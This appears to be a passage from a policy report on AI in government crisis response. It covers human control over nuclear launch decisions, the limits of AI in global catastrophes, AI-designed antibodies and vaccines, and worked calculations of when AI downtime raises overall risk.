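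Simulations in which AI models play leaders are also only an indirect test of AI advice, because a real adviser would summarise evidence or suggest options that a president could reject. Since the models did not make concessions, it is worth checking whether an AI adviser would leave concessions out of the options it suggests. A better experiment would put teams of experienced officials in a simulated crisis, randomly give some an AI adviser and others only human advisers, and compare their decisions. It could include false warnings to see which teams noticed them.

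### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* reports that the United States had sought such a statement for a couple of years, and presents the statement as evidence of shared intent rather than as an agreement.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* compares the countries' positions as of July 2026:

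| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 law makes it policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing those decisions. |
| Russia | Its 2026 report to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty conference gives human judgement a decisive role. It opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not define them. |
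| China | A November 2025 white paper calls for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons to be under human control. |

Britain and France have made commitments similar to the American one, and India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control. Cotton said in 2024 that US strategic forces prohibit AI from authorising nuclear operations. However, no treaty binds the major nuclear powers to this principle. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits, and no active talks among these powers on how to put the principle into practice.

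Military work on AI has continued without such an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls on every nuclear-armed country to review how AI could cause its safeguards to fail. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need to turn the general promise of human control into specific operational safeguards.

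### Why a human decision is not enough

Suppose a president receives a software-generated summary that puts the probability of an attack at 97% and lists three ways to retaliate. The president still makes the decision, so the government has kept its promise to leave that decision to a human. But if the software has misinterpreted the sensor data, and every adviser in the conference has seen the same summary, nobody has the information needed to reject the warning. Having only three minutes to decide makes this worse, as does automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much.

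Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons cover different steps. The statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use the weapons, and the 2024 American law covers carrying out that decision. The American promise of May 2026 also covers the information behind the decision, but an official who only forwarded an AI summary could still count as the human in the loop.

The false alarms suggest more specific rules. Satellite and radar data should reach at least two command centres without passing through the same software. Displays should show when the sensors disagree instead of combining them into one score. Officers should practise with convincing false warnings, and at least one adviser should have the job of arguing that the warning is wrong.

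Governments can also give leaders more time to decide in ways that don't involve AI. Most of the pressure to decide within minutes comes from the fear of losing land-based missiles or contact with nuclear forces. A president who is confident that submarines could retaliate after an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real. Chambers and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the forces and their communications. But they advise against giving up the option of a rapid launch, because they think it helps deter an attack.

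## Do gains in ordinary disasters carry over to global catastrophes?

Most of the evidence on AI in government comes from emergencies in which electricity, networks and foreign suppliers kept working. Although COVID-19 was global, it left all three largely intact, but a nuclear war or a much deadlier pandemic might not. Some gains should still carry over, especially from systems that don't need past examples of the event. But an AI system that helps in most disasters can raise the overall risk if it tends to fail in the worst ones and officials can no longer manage without it.

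### Why the gains may not carry over

Machine learning models have few or no global catastrophes to train on. Even a river model trained on data from thousands of gauges missed the rarest floods. In Togo, phone data lost much of their value for identifying people in need within about 18 months, and a catastrophe could change who needs help within days.

Other tools designed around past events have the same weakness. In 2026, Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire ebolavirus, caused a large outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The most common frontline test detects Zaire but not Bundibugyo, which substantially delayed the confirmation and isolation of cases, according to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026).

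A global catastrophe would also hit the people who normally help. Togo's rural payments relied on an American charity and foreign academics. Microsoft's lab could hardly map damage for a hundred governments in one week if half its analysts were ill. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of research on threats including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and pandemics, concludes that nowhere on Earth is resilient to all of them. Australia is resilient to the widest range of these threats, but even it would need continued trade.

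Some global catastrophes would cut power and networks. After two Florida hurricanes, poor wireless connections alone delayed drone images by about a day. A long blackout could stop both an AI system and its backup at the same time.

Someone who releases an engineered pathogen could study a government's surveillance and try to evade it, whereas an earthquake doesn't react to a damage map. Fraudsters already use new schemes to evade fraud-detection models.

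Better information also achieves little if leaders won't act on it. China was slow to respond to COVID-19 partly for political reasons, and formal preparedness scores were a poor guide to how countries fared. Funding also depends on political will. A hundred days into the Bundibugyo emergency, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, still needed US$128 million to keep its vaccine programme on track (Lurie and Kelland, 2026, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*).

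### Why they may carry over

General-purpose models don't need examples of the exact event. Microsoft's faster mapping method uses such a model and needs only a few labelled buildings from the new disaster. A language model can summarise the first reports of an unknown disease or translate instructions about fallout, but nobody has tested how well this would work in a catastrophe.

AI is also quickly becoming cheaper. If costs fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $1 million today will cost $10,000 in two years. A small country could then afford it, and a large one could keep a spare system at a separate site. But governments would have to buy the spare beforehand, because a catastrophe could stop the supply of chips.

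AI could do some of the work of staff who are ill. For example, if an agency's 100 staff decide 1,000 claims a day and 30 of them fall ill, the rest can decide 700. An assistant that saves each person 4% of their time, as British officials estimated for Copilot, would raise that only to about 730. Software that could safely decide 30% of claims by itself would make up the other 300. If claims also doubled, it would have to decide 65% of them, including many that staff would normally want to examine. Surge capacity therefore depends on how much work AI can do unsupervised, which the trials of office assistants did not measure.

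### Faster design of vaccines and drugs

AI's clearest progress against new threats has been in designing antibodies, proteins that bind to a virus and can stop it infecting cells. *Generation of antigen-specific paired-chain antibodies using large language models* (2025) introduced MAGE, a model that learns from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as a language model learns from text. Given a viral protein, MAGE proposes human antibodies against it without starting from an existing one. Of 20 made and tested against the virus that causes COVID-19, nine bound to their target, and two of those neutralised several variants, according to *Broad Neutralizing Antibodies Against SARS-CoV-2*. MAGE also produced working antibodies against a bird flu strain that was not in its training data, in five of 18 attempts.

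The same review describes how Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used another AI method to repair an antibody that the Omicron variant had weakened. The repair took three weeks and four changes to the antibody, and made the antibody roughly 100 times more potent against two forms of Omicron. These are laboratory results, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI can speed antibody design to thwart novel viruses* (2025) quotes the leader of the MAGE study calling that study "an important early milestone".

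One AI-designed vaccine has been tested in people. A Cambridge team used machine learning to find features common to sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the SARS and COVID-19 viruses, and combined them in a single antigen, the part of a vaccine that trains the immune system. The University of Cambridge's *New universal vaccine technology could protect us from future virus outbreaks* reports that the vaccine was safe in 39 volunteers and triggered immune responses to several of these viruses, including some found in bats.

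The trial provides little support for the university's description of its method as "future proof". The immune response was "modest but variable", according to the published results quoted in pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine*. All the volunteers had already had at least two COVID-19 vaccinations, which makes the new vaccine's effect harder to isolate. Testing was also slow. Recruitment ran from December 2021 to September 2023, according to the ISRCTN registry's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*, and the results came out in June 2026. A larger trial is still needed to show whether the vaccine gives strong, broad protection.

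The Bundibugyo outbreak shows how much time the later steps take. Researchers gave the first trial doses of new vaccines 80 days after the DRC reported its first case, less than half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. Lurie and Kelland credit this speed to existing vaccine technologies and to networks of laboratories, manufacturers and regulators CEPI had set up in advance. They do not attribute any of it to AI. Yet the first vaccine designed for this virus did not enter efficacy testing until 30 November, when the DRC had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

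That was about 197 days after the declaration of an international emergency. If AI had cut two weeks from design work, and every later step had happened two weeks earlier as a result, the wait would have been 7% shorter. This would still have been worthwhile. Confirmed cases stood at just over 7,200 in mid-September, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), which implies an average rise of about 63 a day from then until the end of November. Two weeks at that rate is roughly 880 cases, though a vaccine would have prevented only some of them.

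AI screening also identified 23 possible antiviral drugs during the outbreak, as Drug Target Review reports, but these too need testing. In *Artificial intelligence directed computational protein design*, Kaushik and Re (2026) conclude from COVID-19 that faster computation does not automatically improve public health, because laboratory validation, manufacturing and regulation can hold a product back. AI may help with some of these steps. For example, PATH's *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* describes an assessment of AI for drafting trial protocols. But researchers running a vaccine trial must still wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill.

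Designing and testing broad vaccines before an outbreak, as the Cambridge team hopes to do, would save the most time. Such a vaccine might work well against a natural relative of a known virus, but it would offer less protection against an attacker, who could choose a virus from a group that the vaccine does not cover.

### How often can the AI fail?

The three-layer calculation shows when AI's failures would outweigh its benefits. Let the chance that a catastrophe begins be 10%, the chance that the response then fails 20%, and the chance that recovery fails after that 10%. The overall risk is

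10% × 20% × 10% = 0.2%.

Now a government adopts AI that cuts the chance of a failed response to 15% when it works. When it is down, the chance rises to 30%, because staff have stopped practising the old methods. If the AI is down in a share d of such crises, the response fails with probability

15% × (1 − d) + 30% × d.

| Share of such crises in which AI is down | Chance that the response fails | Overall risk |
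|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 0.165% |
| 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 0.225% |

The gain disappears if the AI is down in more than a third of such crises. The overall risk is about a sixth lower than without AI if the system is down in 10% of them, and an eighth higher if it is down in 50%. Ordinary reliability figures are little help in determining which case applies, because a system that works 99% of the year could still fail in half of all catastrophes if catastrophes tend to cut its power.

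The threshold is

(old failure rate − rate with working AI) / (rate with AI down − rate with working AI).

Several changes would move it:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Working AI cuts response failure to 10% instead of 15% | 50% |
| Staff keep practising, so failure rises only to 22% when AI is down | 71% |
| Old methods lapse further, so failure rises to 40% | 20% |
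| AI also raises the chance of failed recovery from 10% to 12% | 11% |

Regular practice raises the threshold more than the better AI does. If staff kept all their old skills, losing the AI would only return them to the original 20%, so no amount of downtime would make the government worse off than before. Damage to recovery lowers the threshold sharply because it applies even when the AI works. For example, a country could give up local food stocks because software had made its supply chains more efficient.

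The example also treats AI failure as unrelated to the severity of the crisis, but the crises that disable AI may be the hardest to recover from. Suppose a fifth of crises disable the AI, and recovery fails in 30% of those but only 5% of the others. The average is still 10%, so the risk without AI is still 0.2%. But AI raises it to 0.24%, even though a fifth is well below the threshold of a third.

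These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Agencies could measure part of the answer by running exercises with and without AI, but they can't measure how likely the AI is to survive a nuclear war.

### Planning around capabilities

Governments can't reliably predict which catastrophe will come, so they could plan around what they would need to do in many different ones. Britain's main risk plan before COVID-19 was for influenza, and it didn't anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to plan around capabilities for crises caused by AI. According to the paper, Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or below a minimum likelihood, which can exclude new and extreme dangers.

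The method starts with a varied set of scenarios, chosen by combining features such as whether someone intended the harm. It then lists capabilities a government might need, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each pair of scenario and capability, raters judge whether the capability would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects. Officials can then look for capabilities that help in many scenarios, or those that matter only in the worst ones.

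In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules for setting priorities, but not when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing AI systems in use qualified in 32%. All but one of the capabilities rated generally had to be prepared in advance. The researchers treat these results as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice.

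The approach suits other catastrophes, and governments already use versions of it. Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026. A government might need to ration food after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or a pandemic that kept lorry drivers at home, whereas vaccines would help only in the pandemic. Governments can use the same comparison to judge which gains from AI are likely to carry over. Software that pays people quickly is a better candidate than river forecasting, because it is useful in many kinds of emergency and not only in floods.

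But the choice of scenarios can distort the results. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of capabilities concerned terrorism, so the list gave that threat too much weight. Counting every scenario equally also gives a likely pandemic the same weight as a very unlikely eruption. Officials still need forecasts to decide how much to spend on each hazard, especially hazards with long records, such as floods. The method also concerns acute response, so it would be of little help in working out how to prevent a nuclear war.

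Planners could improve the method by also asking whether each capability would still work without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists, as an example of a resilience measure, systems designed to let people keep critical functions going when AI fails. A government that can pay people only while its cloud provider is running might be unable to pay them in a war, even though it could in a flood.

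### Strong and weak states

Weak states may gain more from AI because they have fewer existing methods to lose. If a weak state's response would fail 60% of the time without AI, 50% with working AI and 65% when the AI is down, then AI reduces failures overall unless it is down more than 67% of the time. That threshold is twice that of the stronger state above. However, a weak state's AI may be down more often because the state has a less reliable power supply and less influence over foreign suppliers.

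Early detection of outbreaks is a promising use of AI. An official at the World Health Organization's African office says that epidemic intelligence, the systematic collection and analysis of outbreak signals, has cut detection time from seven days to two, according to ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). This is one official's account, and AI's share of the improvement is unclear. But if cases double every five days, responding five days sooner means facing half as many. Other countries also have more time before the disease reaches them.

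Weak states may struggle to act on what they learn. In August, Lurie and Kelland judged surveillance and contact tracing in the DRC too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout. CEPI has since put US$3.9 million into outbreak modelling and analysis in the DRC and Uganda, but modelling can't replace contact tracing.

Strong states will probably gain more from AI that speeds up vaccine design, because they have the laboratories, money and staff to act on its results. They may also lose more in a catastrophe that cuts power and trade, because more of their services depend on both. *No Place to Hide?* finds that good governance, self-sufficiency in food and decentralised systems with no single point of failure all help places withstand many kinds of catastrophe. A well-governed rich country may be giving up the last two if it runs its hospitals, payments and food distribution through the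 same few cloud providers.
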